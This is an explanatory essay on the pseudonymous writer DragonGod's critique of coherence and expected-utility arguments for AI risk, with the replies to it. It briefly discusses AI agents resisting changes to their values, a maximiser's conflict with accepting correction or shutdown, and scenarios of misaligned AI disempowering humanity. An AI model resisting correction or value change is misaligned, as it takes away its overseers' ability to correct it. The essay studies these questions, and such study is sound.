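# DragonGod's case against the expected-utility picture of AI risk

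## Who DragonGod is and the argument they questioned

An expected-utility maximiser assigns every outcome a fixed number and always picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. From the late 2000s, much theoretical writing on AI risk modelled very capable AI this way. Writers used the model to predict that such an AI would gather resources, resist shutdown and protect its goals from change. DragonGod, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum (two linked discussion sites for this kind of theory), argued that powerful AI systems need not take this form and that the case for AI risk should not depend on it.

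DragonGod's profile describes them as an aspiring alignment theorist with a background in theoretical computer science, who wants theories of intelligent systems to stay rooted in the intelligent systems that exist. Their main posts run from December 2022 to April 2023. In the first, DragonGod asked why the field concentrated on expected-utility maximisers. "Incentives and Selection" followed on 26 February 2023, "Contra 'Strong Coherence'" on 4 March, "Is 'Strong Coherence' Anti-Natural?" on 11 April and "Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves" on 24 April. DragonGod uses "strong coherence" to mean having unchangeable final goals. The site estimates that each post takes between one and five minutes to read. DragonGod marked the December post "Unsure" and warned in a footnote that, because they wrote it quickly, they may have used stronger language than they felt.

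### Expected utility and its axioms

Take a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Its expected monetary value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4), or £3. The philosopher Adam Bales starts from this bet in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) and then makes two changes to get the general theory. Money isn't all that people care about, so utilities, numbers for how desirable the agent finds each outcome, replace the pounds. And agents seldom know the true chances, so their own degrees of belief replace the odds of the coin. The expected utility of an act a is then

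EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) × U(s, a),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world s, Cr(s) is the agent's degree of belief in s, and U(s, a) is the utility of what happens if the agent does a in that state.

Few agents carry such numbers around. What makes the theory applicable to them is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It starts from preferences between prospects, meaning outcomes or gambles over outcomes, and has four conditions:

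- Completeness: for any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C with good enough odds beats having B for sure, and some gamble with bad enough odds loses to it.
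- Independence: an agent that prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin flip between tea and water to a coin flip between coffee and water.

An agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility for some utility function if and only if it meets all four conditions. The theorem concerns only the pattern of choices and leaves open what goes on inside the agent.

### The money pump

The coherence argument is meant to supply a reason, missing from the theorem itself, to expect that an AI will meet the theorem's conditions. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 dollar for any swap it likes. It starts with C. It pays a dollar to trade C for B, another to trade B for A, and a third to trade A for C. It now has C again but has lost 3 dollars, and a trader can repeat the cycle until the agent runs out of money. Philosophers call such a sequence of trades a money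 pump.

An agent that competent people have built, tested and improved would presumably not lose its money like this. If violating any of the four axioms exposes an agent to some such loss, then capable agents will come to satisfy the axioms, and so will choose like expected-utility maximisers. Bales traces the argument to Steve Omohundro's papers of 2007 and 2008 and to later essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reports that people usually went on to conclude that an advanced AI will be goal-directed, meaning that it will consistently do whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

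### Incomplete preferences

The agent in the cycle has strict preferences that contradict each other. Completeness can fail without any contradiction, because having no preference between two things is different from being indifferent between them. The philosopher Elliott Thornley illustrates the difference in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone who was indifferent between them would prefer the egg if a dollar were added to it. But the person choosing may well still have no preference, in which case they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

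The alignment researcher John Wentworth had already proposed a subagents model, in which such gaps arise naturally. In this model, an agent is a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. Suppose two members value three options as follows.

| Option | First member | Second member |
|---|---|---|
| A+ | 3 | 1 |
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 |

The committee prefers A+ to A, since the first member gains and the second loses nothing. It has no preference between B and either of the others, because the members disagree. No single utility function fits this. *Why Not Subagents?*, which Wentworth wrote with a co-author, gives the proof using pizza as the example. If "no preference" meant equal utility, A+ and A would both have the same utility as B, and therefore as each other, which contradicts the preference for A+.

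Now suppose the agent holds A+ and accepts any trade that isn't strictly worse than what it has. It will swap A+ for B, then B for A, and finish with A when it could have kept A+. This is the money pump against incomplete preferences, and there are at least two ways to avoid it. If either member can veto a trade, the first member blocks the move from A+ to B, which would take that member from 3 to 1. Or the agent can follow Thornley's proposed rule of never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. The agent may still trade A+ for B, but it then refuses A because A is worse than the A+ it gave up. It doesn't regard refusing as a loss, since it has no preference between A and B. Thornley shows that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming and it can reason backwards from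 them.

The veto can also leave the committee worse off. Suppose the same committee starts at A and is offered B, with a chance to trade B for A+ afterwards. The first member vetoes B because it would take them from 2 down to 1. The committee then never reaches A+, which it would have preferred to A. *Why Not Subagents?*, by Wentworth and a co-author, argues that this is a reason to expect incomplete preferences to disappear. The members can do better by agreeing in advance to allow some trades, and such agreements fill in the missing preferences until the committee behaves like a single maximiser.

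Thornley replied that an agent which looks ahead can reach A+ without a binding agreement. Wentworth answered that real agents rarely know what trades they will be offered. Assigning probabilities to future offers partly answers this objection. Suppose the committee thinks there is an even chance that it will be offered A+ after trading A for B, and plans to accept. The trade is then worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2 to the first member and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 to the second, compared with 2 and 1 for keeping A, so neither has a reason to veto it. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives general proofs that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid both the pumps that force a loss and those that merely allow one.

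Thornley's rule erodes the preference gaps it protects, because every refused option constrains later choices. An agent that has refused enough options will act as though its preferences were complete. Thornley accepted this when readers raised it, but added that it might take a very long time or never happen. So a careful agent could have stable incomplete preferences. These examples give no evidence about whether training would produce them.

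### Whether there is a coherence theorem

Writers on AI risk had often said that "coherence theorems" prove that an agent must either be representable as an expected-utility maximiser or be liable to choose strategies that some available alternative beats. Thornley's larger complaint was that none of the theorems they cited proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and its relatives by Savage and by Bolker and Jeffrey link axioms to utility functions and don't involve losses. The Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences, and Cox's theorem is also about beliefs. The complete class theorem comes closest, since it concerns beaten strategies and has a conclusion about expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

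One commenter called Thornley's title "just straightforwardly wrong", pointing out that the theorems exist and are plainly about a kind of coherence. The commenter also thought completeness seemed reasonable to assume, and challenged Thornley to describe a powerful, economically useful system that lacked it and didn't look foolish. Another reader offered a small theorem that an agent has no cycles in its preferences if it puts a price on every swap and nobody can money-pump it. Thornley agreed that this was a theorem but observed that it only rules out cycles, which is well short of establishing a utility function.

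The title does overstate. If "an agent" is replaced with "an agent with complete and transitive preferences", the complete class theorem establishes much of what people wanted. But those added conditions are the ones in dispute, and someone who knew only the popular form of the argument would not have known it relied on them. The second reader disagreed about the wording but conceded the point that matters most for DragonGod's case, that theorems of this sort are not enough to make the argument for AI risk and that someone still has to show why an AI would be goal-directed.

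### What Bales makes of the argument

Bales also rejects the argument, for largely different reasons. He suspects that the money pump for completeness does work when the aim is only to model how an AI behaves. He thinks continuity is the axiom that lacks a money pump. An agent violates continuity if it will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster, and still pay a penny when the risk is 1%, 0.1% or any smaller chance. Its behaviour may look odd, but it hasn't taken a guaranteed loss. An AI that gave infinite weight to the suffering of infinitely many people would behave like this, and there is no obvious way for an adversary to profit from it.

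Bales also doubts that developers or competition would remove every weakness that a money pump could exploit. Company boards operate under heavy commercial pressure and still decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. With three directors, one majority may favour X over Y, another Y over Z and a third Z over X. Protection from money pumps is of little use if nobody can run one, and people who want to exploit an agent usually have easier means, such as lying to it or threatening it. Removing the weaknesses also takes effort that could have gone into, say, understanding the stock market better, and exact expected-utility calculation is computationally intractable when the agent's picture of the world is detailed.

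His last objection would hold even if the rest of the argument were correct. Any behaviour maximises some utility function. Suppose an agent trades in a circle, paying a penny each time to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple. It could still be maximising utility if it values a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. So we learn nothing from being told that an AI maximises expected utility unless we also know what kind of utility function it has.

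Bales thinks that pressure to make systems competent will probably push them closer to being expected-utility maximisers than they would otherwise have been, mostly in situations that they often meet and in which others could exploit them. This is much weaker than the original conclusion, and it doesn't imply the alarming predictions, which need a separate argument about which goals an AI is likely to have.

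Bales also notes a more radical objection, which Scott Garrabrant made in a comment under DragonGod's December post. Garrabrant objects to the independence axiom. The usual defence of that axiom assumes that an agent stops caring about possibilities once its observations have ruled them out. Updateless decision theories reject this assumption. Suppose a reliable predictor flips a coin. On one result, the predictor asks you for 50 dollars. On the other, it gives you a million, but only if you are the kind of agent who would have paid. An agent that pays when asked is letting the other result affect its choice, even though it knows that result didn't happen. Garrabrant accepted that rational agents may have utility functions, but he saw no good argument that they must.

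### DragonGod's exchange with niplav

DragonGod contributed only briefly to this dispute. In a thread preserved in *All of DragonGod's Comments + Replies*, they asked for the best arguments that expected-utility maximisers adequately describe the behaviour of powerful AI, even if not its mechanism. A LessWrong user called niplav gave the standard answer that an agent that breaks the axioms will lose out wherever others can exploit it, and that a world of competing AI systems would contain many agents able to do so. DragonGod replied that the preconditions don't hold. Humans don't have complete preferences, and an agent with incomplete preferences can be safe from exploitation without a single fixed utility function over states of the world. The psychologists Sher and McKenzie (2022) also question the completeness axiom, calling it "normatively dubious" in *Incomplete preferences and rational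 framing effects*.

niplav then asked what a violation of completeness would even look like from outside. Put an agent in front of two possible histories of the universe and let it choose. If it reliably takes one, its behaviour has revealed a preference. If it chooses at random, niplav guessed, someone can exploit it. And it can't walk away, because there are only the two options.

This objection works well against anyone who looks at one pair of options at a time, but less well against a pattern of choices over several. An agent that always takes A+ over A, but wavers between B and each of them, has a gap in its preferences that no single ranking captures. If it remembers what it has given up, its wavering need not leave it worse off. One can still insist on a utility function by defining it over entire histories, including the agent's memory of past offers. DragonGod replied elsewhere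 in the thread that every behaviour then counts as maximising, even that of an agent caught in a money pump, so the coherence argument loses its force. The example of the apple, the banana and the carrot raises the same difficulty.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, another commenter in the thread, thought the interesting question was how systems come to have complete preferences. That question falls under selection theorems, which are results about what kinds of agent evolution or training will favour.

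### Shard theory

DragonGod's doubts also came from shard theory, a hypothesis that Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed about how training shapes values. According to the theory, reinforcement learning gives a system many separate influences on its decisions, called shards, rather than one final goal. Each shard becomes active in the kinds of situation where similar behaviour earned reward before. Which preferences affect a decision therefore depends on the context, and the preferences can change as learning continues.

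A shard is usually much simpler than a member of Wentworth's committee. Shard theory's proponents compared most shards, as optimisers, to a bacterium or a thermostat. In *ricraz's Shortform*, Richard Ngo (ricraz) objected that this emphasis on simplicity hides the idea's most useful part, that simple heuristics may combine into agents that do pursue consequences. In *Is Strong Coherence Anti-Natural?*, DragonGod called subagents very close to an ideal model of agency and left them out of the critique for the time being, while using shard theory's account of values to describe humans and animals.

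## Selection theorems and the cost of calculating consequences

A money pump shows what an agent can lose by having certain preferences, but it doesn't show that those preferences will disappear. They will disappear only if some process favours agents that lack them, such as natural selection, the training of a neural network or competition between firms. *Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, September 2021) proposed a research programme on what such processes favour.

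The Kelly criterion is one existing result of this kind. Suppose gamblers bet repeatedly, at even money, on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Staking everything on heads gives the highest expected winnings on each toss, but leaves a gambler only a 0.6% chance of having any money after ten tosses. In the long run, money grows fastest for gamblers who stake 20% of what they have each time, which is the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth. After enough tosses, these gamblers will hold nearly all the money, whatever they were trying to achieve.

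Wentworth wanted theorems about an agent's "type signature", a term he borrowed from programming. It covers the agent's parts, what passes between them, and how they relate to the physical system the agent runs on. In the coherence theorems, for example, the parts are a utility function and a probability distribution, and the agent deals with the world only through a menu of bets. A theorem usually assumes some of the signature and derives the rest.

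Wentworth's programme began from a complaint much like DragonGod's, that the coherence theorems assume the wrong things. He explains in *Selection Theorems* that he arrived at his committee model of agents after trying and failing to apply the theorems to financial markets. When the alignment researcher Rohin Shah summarised the programme in the comments, Wentworth objected that the theorems' hidden assumptions are too strong for humans. One of these is that the agent has no internal state, such as a memory that affects what it wants. Shah had suggested that trained AI systems might fit the theorems better, but Wentworth replied that they often have internal state too.

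### The analogy with sorting

DragonGod replied at length during LessWrong's review of its 2021 posts. The reply was enthusiastic about selection theorems and considered them the most promising approach within agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are. The site published the voting results on 1 February 2023, so the reply dates from the winter of 2022–23, close to DragonGod's December post on expected-utility maximisers. An organiser announced in *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase* that the reply had won a $100 prize.

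The reply's main analogy is with a proof about sorting. Suppose a program sorts a list by comparing two items at a time. Four items can come in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 different orders, but four comparisons, each with two possible answers, can produce only 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 patterns of answers. Some orders would produce the same pattern, so the program would have to treat them alike. It needs at least five comparisons, which give 32 patterns. The same counting shows that a list of 1,000 items needs at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case. Neither a faster chip nor a cleverer program can lower this minimum, provided that the program sorts by comparing pairs.

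DragonGod hoped for guarantees about AI safety that would likewise hold regardless of hardware and training method. They were most excited by what they tentatively called convergence theorems, which would describe the properties that optimisation for some objective produces in the limit. A safety property of this kind would become more dependable as systems grew. It might also be easier to prove, because limits are often simpler to analyse than the stages before them. For example, one can ignore the hardware when comparing two algorithms on ever larger inputs, but not when comparing them on inputs of one particular size.

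Everyone agrees exactly what a sorted list is, which gives the sorting proof an advantage that AI safety lacks. DragonGod's one example of a safety result was negative, the view of some researchers that expected-utility maximisation conflicts with corrigibility (willingness to accept correction and shutdown). DragonGod presented this as a kind of impossibility result, but a footnote to the reply reports that the researcher Jessica Taylor regarded it as more of a research intuition than a theorem. DragonGod expected no fundamental difficulty in getting positive results, but didn't prove any. The bound on sorting also holds for a list of four, whereas we might learn little about any system that people actually build from a result that holds only in the limit.

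### Products of optimisation that aren't agents

DragonGod's main reservation was that the coherence theorems assume preferences are static, path-independent and complete. Static preferences don't change with time. Path-independent preferences don't depend on how the agent reached its present situation, so someone who would have grown attached to whichever city they settled in violates this assumption. DragonGod thought that neither humans nor financial markets fit these assumptions, even though markets are fairly hard to exploit.

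They also doubted that "agent" was the right starting point. A base language model, trained only to predict text, is powerful but doesn't look much like an agent. You can call a pocket calculator an agent too, but that doesn't help you predict what it will do. DragonGod therefore proposed to study artifacts, meaning anything that an optimisation process produces. The human brain is an artifact of natural selection, a trained network is an artifact of gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment used in training), and 1.41421356237 is an artifact of Newton's method for approximating the square root of 2.

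This gives two kinds of theorem to look for. A constructor theorem would start from an objective and derive what sort of artifact results from optimising for it. An artifact theorem would start from a kind of artifact, such as a generally intelligent system, and derive which objectives could have produced it.

The December post and its comments contain a rough sketch of a constructor theorem. Perfect play at noughts and crosses takes very little skill, so even unlimited selection for winning at it would yield a weak and narrow system. The board's nine squares can be filled in at most 362,880 orders. Selection for Go would yield a far more powerful but still narrow system. People write about nearly everything, however, and DragonGod expected that selection for predicting a large and varied body of text would converge on general intelligence, and that language models could in principle become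 far better than humans.

Another user, cubefox, disputed the last step. DragonGod had argued that predicting human text takes vastly superhuman ability, because the predictor has to model whatever produced the text, including the events the text reports. cubefox replied that imitating a chimpanzee perfectly would probably also take superhuman intelligence, but the result would only act like a chimpanzee. The two claims are compatible. A predictor may contain knowledge that never shows in its output, because its task is to write what a person would have written. Whether anyone can draw that knowledge out depends on what further training the predictor gets.

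Another problem with DragonGod's revision is that it describes an optimisation process by its objective and leaves out nearly everything else. DragonGod thought that two processes with the same objective, the same space of possible designs and the same optimising power are identical for these purposes. But many different networks can score equally well on the same training data and then behave differently on new data. The network that training finds depends on the method, and anyone judging whether a system is safe needs to know which network that is.

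### What researchers have proved

DragonGod's reply set out a programme but offered no new theorems. The researcher Thomas Kwa commented on Wentworth's post a couple of years after it appeared, saying he had seen little research on selection theorems since and wondering whether the field was ready for them. Kwa still valued the post for the lesson that any argument from coherence has to become an argument about selection.

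There were some results. Under the original post, Linda Linsefors offered one from a paper she wrote with Caspar Oesterheld, Joar Skalse and James Bell. They studied simple learning algorithms in settings where the reward depends both on what the agent does and on how likely it was to act in a certain way, and proved some facts about how the algorithms behave. Wentworth agreed that this counted.

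Later work has mostly dealt with world models, which are agents' internal pictures of how their environments work. LessWrong's topic page, *Selection Theorems*, lists two December 2024 explanations of a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. They proved that an agent that performs nearly as well as possible under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximately correct causal model of it. In their proof, they vary the environment and use the points where the agent's decision switches to reconstruct what causes what.

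In 2025 Richens and three co-authors proved a related result in *General Agents Need World Models*. If an agent can reliably achieve a wide range of goals that take many steps, then its choices contain a model that predicts the effects of its actions. An observer can extract this model by asking the agent to pursue either the goal that some action succeeds at most k times in 100 tries or the goal that it succeeds more than k times. If the agent changes its choice when k is around 70, it evidently puts the chance of success at about 70%. The more steps an agent can handle, the more accurate its model must be.

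These are the kind of theorem Wentworth and DragonGod wanted, since they hold for any architecture and training method. But they concern what a capable agent knows and take its goals as given. In the 2025 result, the experimenter supplies the goals. An agent could satisfy the theorem while having no lasting goal of its own, so neither result shows whether selection favours a fixed utility function.

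### Whether selection produces a single maximiser

In his reply to DragonGod, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel said he thought that selection does push agents towards the expected-utility axioms. In his account, selection first removes agents that others can exploit, which still leaves agents with incomplete preferences. It then favours those of Wentworth's committees whose members agree to give up some vetoes, which completes the committees' preferences. Once preferences are nearly complete, the usual money pumps apply and push the agent towards the remaining axioms.

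He compared the middle step to a prisoner's dilemma. To see why, suppose the first member values A at 10 and B at 0, the second values A at 0 and B at 10, and each values a dollar at 1. The committee starts with A or B, with even odds. Someone then offers it the other option plus a dollar in exchange for the one it has. The members decide beforehand whether to keep their vetoes. Each cell gives the first member's expected value, then the second's.

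| | Second keeps veto | Second gives up veto |
|---|---|---|
| First keeps veto | 5, 5 | 10.5, 0.5 |
| First gives up veto | 0.5, 10.5 | 6, 6 |

Each member does better by keeping its veto, whatever the other does, but if both keep their vetoes, they get 5 each when they could have had 6. Oldenziel suggested that the members might learn to cooperate if the offers keep coming and nobody knows when they will stop. Binding contracts would also help. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth credits this point to Nate Soares and admits that his original model went wrong by letting the members trade goods but not make contracts.

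The argument depends on the vetoes. In a related discussion, Nina Panickssery pointed out that an agent can have incomplete preferences for other reasons, such as missing information or limited computing power. Such an agent could swap A for B plus a dollar, then B for A plus a dollar, and end up two dollars richer with its preferences as incomplete as before. DragonGod defended the committee model here by saying that it describes an agent's choices and makes no claim about the agent's inner parts. But Panickssery's example is also about choices, since a committee of vetoing members would have refused both swaps. Some agents with incomplete preferences are therefore under no pressure of this kind to complete them.

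Some pressure also runs in the opposite direction, because each new preference may complete a cycle that somebody can exploit. Oldenziel describes one way a single maximiser could emerge. How often this happens depends on how often training or competition presents a system with offers that exploit such cycles, and nobody in the exchange had evidence about that.

### Where the consequences get calculated

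Even if selection favours maximisers, it can only produce ones that can run on the resources available. DragonGod turned to this limit on 7 April 2023, in a post about an essay by the researcher Beren Millidge that distinguishes direct from amortised optimisation. A child who works out 7 × 8 by adding up eight sevens is optimising directly, finding the answer when it is needed. A child who remembers 56 from the times table is using amortised optimisation, reusing earlier work with almost no effort. A trained neural network is mostly like the second child.

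The computation required for direct optimisation grows very quickly as an agent looks further ahead. An agent with 10 options at each step, looking 10 steps ahead, has 10 billion paths to consider. At a million paths a second, this takes just under three hours. Looking 20 steps ahead at the same speed would take about three million years.

"Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves", which DragonGod posted on 24 April, uses the amount of computation needed to calculate consequences to argue about where optimisation for consequences takes place. The post separates total optimisation, in which a system chooses everything it does for the sake of one objective, from partial optimisation, which covers only some of what it does. People optimise partially when they plan a journey or look for a proof. DragonGod thought total optimisation required far too much computation for a system to do it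 by direct search while running. Yet evolution seems to optimise whole organisms for reproductive success. DragonGod's explanation was that an outer process, such as evolution or training, has more computing power and more time than the systems it produces, and can use actual consequences where they have only predictions. For example, a hare has to predict whether a fox will see it against the snow, but evolution works on what actually happens, since the hares that foxes see leave fewer offspring.

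Readers disagreed about how strongly evolution selects. One estimate was 75 bits per generation and another was between 1 and 5, where each bit halves the number of candidates. Keeping one offspring in 32 amounts to 5 bits, while 75 bits would require keeping one in about 40 billion trillion, so the lower estimate seems much more plausible for animals with ordinary numbers of young. At that rate, evolution is a weak optimiser in any one generation, but DragonGod's argument relies on a great many generations.

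A more serious difficulty is that the outer process can learn only from consequences that have already happened. When circumstances change, an animal or program that can predict consequences has an advantage, so selection will sometimes favour planning, as it did in humans. The argument about the resources needed to calculate consequences rules out only a system that plans everything from scratch.

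Thane Ruthenis made a similar point in an exchange with DragonGod. Ruthenis had argued that training by small improvements would push an agent to pursue its goal at the expense of everything else. DragonGod doubted that an agent which searches directly over its outputs could compete in a complicated environment. Ruthenis answered that an agent can combine such search with habit. A person may decide to make coffee as part of a carefully reasoned plan but leave the hand movements to habit. DragonGod agreed that humans mostly work this way, but denied that this makes them total optimisers.

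Chris Leong objected that if an AI can redesign itself, test the result and keep the changes that work, it is doing what DragonGod had assigned to the outer process. The line between the AI and that process is then no longer clear. Leong later came to agree with part of DragonGod's view.

### Run-time reasoning and AI agents in 2025 and 2026

Two of DragonGod's premises were about the AI of the time and are now out of date. In December 2022 they wrote that the most capable systems weren't agents, and their argument about calculating consequences depends on the premise that a system can do only a little calculation while it is running. Developers now train reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, and deploy them as agents that carry out long tasks, sometimes in large teams. In *DragonGod's Shortform*, DragonGod wrote in late October 2026 that there were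 now superhuman programmers and mathematicians. They counted extra computation at run time and cooperation among many agents as two of the new methods behind recent progress.

The evaluator METR publishes time horizons, which measure the tasks a model can complete by how long they take a skilled human. They don't measure this extra computation, because a model might finish a day's human work with a few minutes of computing or with a great deal more.

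Reasoning models still face a number of paths that grows exponentially with each step, but they avoid searching most of them by using learned judgement to decide which are worth considering. If a model's training lets it discard all but 2 of the 10 options at each step, then looking 10 steps ahead involves 1,024 paths instead of 10 billion. Ruthenis described this mixture of search and learned judgement, and it makes planning feasible in many cases where DragonGod's argument would have suggested it wasn't. It works best in mathematics and programming, where a model can check a proof or run a test before going further.

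DragonGod's account of the outer process has held up better. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts a problem and gets a reward if its answer is correct or its program passes its tests. This training selects on what actually happened, as in the third advantage DragonGod listed. One commenter on the December post had predicted that imitating humans would take AI to about the level of the best humans but not far past it, and that going further would require choosing actions for their consequences. DragonGod had expected text prediction to be enough in principle. The record since then doesn't settle the disagreement, because developers added training on outcomes before finding out how far prediction alone would go.

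A model that spends hours on a proof is still a partial optimiser in DragonGod's sense, because someone else chose the problem and the search ends when the model solves it or gives up. In the October post, DragonGod expected AI to become powerful enough to transform the economy, or to disempower humanity if badly misaligned, even if nobody builds a fully autonomous model with its own humanlike drives.

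## The case against "strong coherence" and the replies to it

DragonGod set out their doubts in December 2022 as a list of confusions, hoping that readers would correct them. Humans show that a system can pursue goals without being an expected-utility maximiser. DragonGod knew of no training method that selects for maximisers, and suspected that anyone who wanted a capable one would have to design it explicitly. Programmers at the time couldn't write even a good image classifier by hand. DragonGod also doubted how much the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, matters in practice. Such combinations may be possible in theory, but if people can only get capable systems by searching for them, the task that guides the search will affect both a system's abilities and its goals.

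In March 2023 DragonGod turned these doubts into a thesis in *Contra “Strong Coherence”*. They called it low-confidence speculation, said they were new to machine learning, and expected their opinions to change significantly within a year. The April post restated the thesis as premises and conclusions.

### What strong coherence means

A strongly coherent system has final goals that never change. DragonGod's more formal version is that the system's decisions come close to following this rule:

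choose the action a that maximises E[U(s′) | a] = Σ P(s′ | a) × U(s′),

where s′ is the next state of the world and the sum runs over all the states that might follow. U has to be one function, and it has to stay the same, so a robot that uses it to deliver parcels must use it for everything else it does.

The trades of apple, banana and carrot showed that any behaviour maximises some utility function, so the definition is empty without a restriction on U. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah constructs such a function for any agent by setting U(h, a) to 1 if a is what the agent would do after the history h, and to 0 otherwise. The agent then gets the highest possible score at every step, however foolish its behaviour. This is why DragonGod's definition uses states and not histories.

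With that restriction, the claim can be false. Suppose a robot prefers more charge to less, and it moves a box from left to right and back again, using one unit of charge each time. If it starts with 10 units, its first move shows that it prefers the box on the right with 9 units to the box on the left with 10. Its second move shows that it prefers the box on the left with 8 units to the box on the right with 9. It must then prefer the box on the left with 8 units to the box on the left with 10. That contradicts its preference for more charge, so no fixed function of position and charge fits this robot.

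### Whether selection produces malleable values

The first premise of the April argument is that search-like processes, such as evolution and gradient descent, produce malleable values, which vary with context and can change. This extends shard theory from reinforcement learning to selection in general. On this view, an intelligent system mostly repeats the kinds of thinking that were associated with better performance in its past. DragonGod added that nobody knows how to produce a sophisticated intelligent system without a search-like process, so the premise should cover all the systems that matter.

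DragonGod's main evidence came from mammals. Fear helped mammals survive, play helped them explore, friendship helped them cooperate, and love helped them reproduce and raise their young. An outside observer could call all of these means to reproductive success, but a dog seems to value play for its own sake, not as a way to have more descendants. DragonGod considered this strong evidence against describing intelligent systems by fixed final goals.

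The example of mammals is strong evidence that evolution didn't give animals its own objective, but weaker evidence that their values are malleable. A dog might maximise a sum of safety, play and company with constant weights, which would still be one utility function. DragonGod therefore needs the further claim that the weights shift with context. Mammal species also aren't independent trials, because they inherited much of their emotional equipment from common ancestors.

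Suppose Maria prefers an apple to cake at her desk, but prefers cake at a party. No utility function over foods alone fits her preferences, but a utility function can fit them if its outcomes include where she eats.

| | Apple | Cake |
|---|---|---|
| Eaten at her desk | 2 | 1 |
| Eaten at a party | 1 | 2 |

So a reversal between contexts doesn't by itself refute the claim that someone has a fixed utility function. Suppose that Maria, while at her desk, has to order her food for tonight's party. A maximiser with these utilities would order cake. But if being at her desk makes apples attractive, she will order the apple, and at the party she may pay a pound to swap it for cake. She has then chosen differently between the same two options, an apple at the party and cake at the party. We could add the place where she makes the choice to the description as well, but a utility function that depends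 on the circumstances of each choice is close to Shah's, which fits any behaviour.

Maria has also lost a pound, and she will probably learn from it. DragonGod allowed for this, since they thought the pressure to avoid plainly wasteful choices acts on the values people already have without replacing them with a single ranking. They quoted Alex Turner's suggestion that utility is like a measuring stick, useful in some situations for stopping a person's shards from wasting resources that could have brought more of what each shard favours. Maria only has to learn to order cake for parties, which she can do without deciding how many cakes a friendship is worth.

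A reader of the March post thought it conflated several things. According to this reader, future AI agents will probably be goal-directed, and their goals will take the form of shards. The shards will gradually stop interfering with each other, but the agent won't want to become a maximiser in everything, because that would mean changing itself against its present preferences. DragonGod strongly upvoted the comment, though they weren't sure "goal-directed" was a helpful word even for humans. The two positions are close, since the reader had given up the single fixed utility function and DragonGod had accepted that some incoherence will disappear, but the two hadn't settled how much.

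Grace had argued in reply to Shah that coherence arguments do imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. DragonGod could accept such a force, provided it stops before the agent has a single fixed goal.

### The pill

The second premise is that systems with malleable values wouldn't rewrite themselves into maximisers. DragonGod asked readers whether they would take a pill that turned them into an expected-utility maximiser with one simple utility function. DragonGod would "most emphatically" refuse. Human values are complicated, and a simple function would leave out most of what a person cares about, so taking the pill would be a very bad choice by the person's current values.

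This reasoning doesn't depend on the values being malleable. A machine that wants only paperclips would, for the same reason, refuse a pill that made it want staples. The thought experiment shows that agents have reason to resist having their values replaced, which is one of the predictions writers on AI risk had drawn from the maximiser model. The answer also depends on what is in the pill, since someone who refuses a simple utility function might accept a very complicated one that keeps everything they care about and removes only the choices they regret.

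A commenter on the April post asked whether DragonGod would take a pill that made them only a bit more coherent, or a bit less. DragonGod said no to both, but would take pills that edited particular values, such as an urge that got in the way of things they cared about more on reflection. The commenter replied that an edit like this seems to make a person more coherent, and asked where a long series of such pills would lead. The series could lead a long way toward coherence, or it could stop early if the person is content to keep the remaining conflicts, such as the pull between work and family. We can't tell which from the thought experiment, and an AI that can edit itself easily would have many more chances to find out than a human does.

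Another commenter expected such an AI to examine its mix of influences and refine them into something more like a utility function, because it would then get more of what it wants. DragonGod replied that this assumed the conclusion, and asked why evolution had not produced simple maximisers if they were the best design. The commenter had also said that perfect coherence is computationally out of reach, even for a superintelligent system, but that this makes no practical difference to us, because an AI that narrowly misses the best plan for turning the universe into paperclips would still kill us. This is a fair objection to any argument that relies on real systems falling short of the formula.

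DragonGod drew two conclusions from these premises. The first is that intelligent systems in the real world do not converge towards strong coherence, so it isn't the ideal form of an effective agent. The second is that strong coherence will not appear naturally in sophisticated systems, even as people scale them up or apply stronger selection.

### Building a maximiser

Neither conclusion rules out somebody building a maximiser on purpose. A commenter on the March post pointed out that agents with malleable values could build separate systems with fixed goals without modifying themselves. DragonGod replied that people can write maximisers for simple virtual worlds but don't know how to design one that is competent in the real world. The only known route to such competence is a search process, which by the first premise produces malleable values.

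The commenter replied that you can always put a mind inside a loop that evaluates plans. A program uses a trained model to propose a hundred plans, uses a model to predict the outcome of each, scores the predictions with a fixed formula and carries out the highest-scoring plan. The models may have whatever values training gave them, but the whole system chooses actions by a fixed rule. The commenter thought this design was strange, inefficient and a very bad idea for most goals, but thought it would improve if people were determined enough.

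This reply is a stronger objection to the argument than any defence of the money pump, because it accepts everything DragonGod believes about training. But the system can choose only among plans the inner model proposes, and it relies on that model's honest predictions. The formula also has to identify the intended states of the world and give sensible scores to strange ones. These difficulties are reasons to expect a bad maximiser before a good one, but they don't show that nobody will build either.

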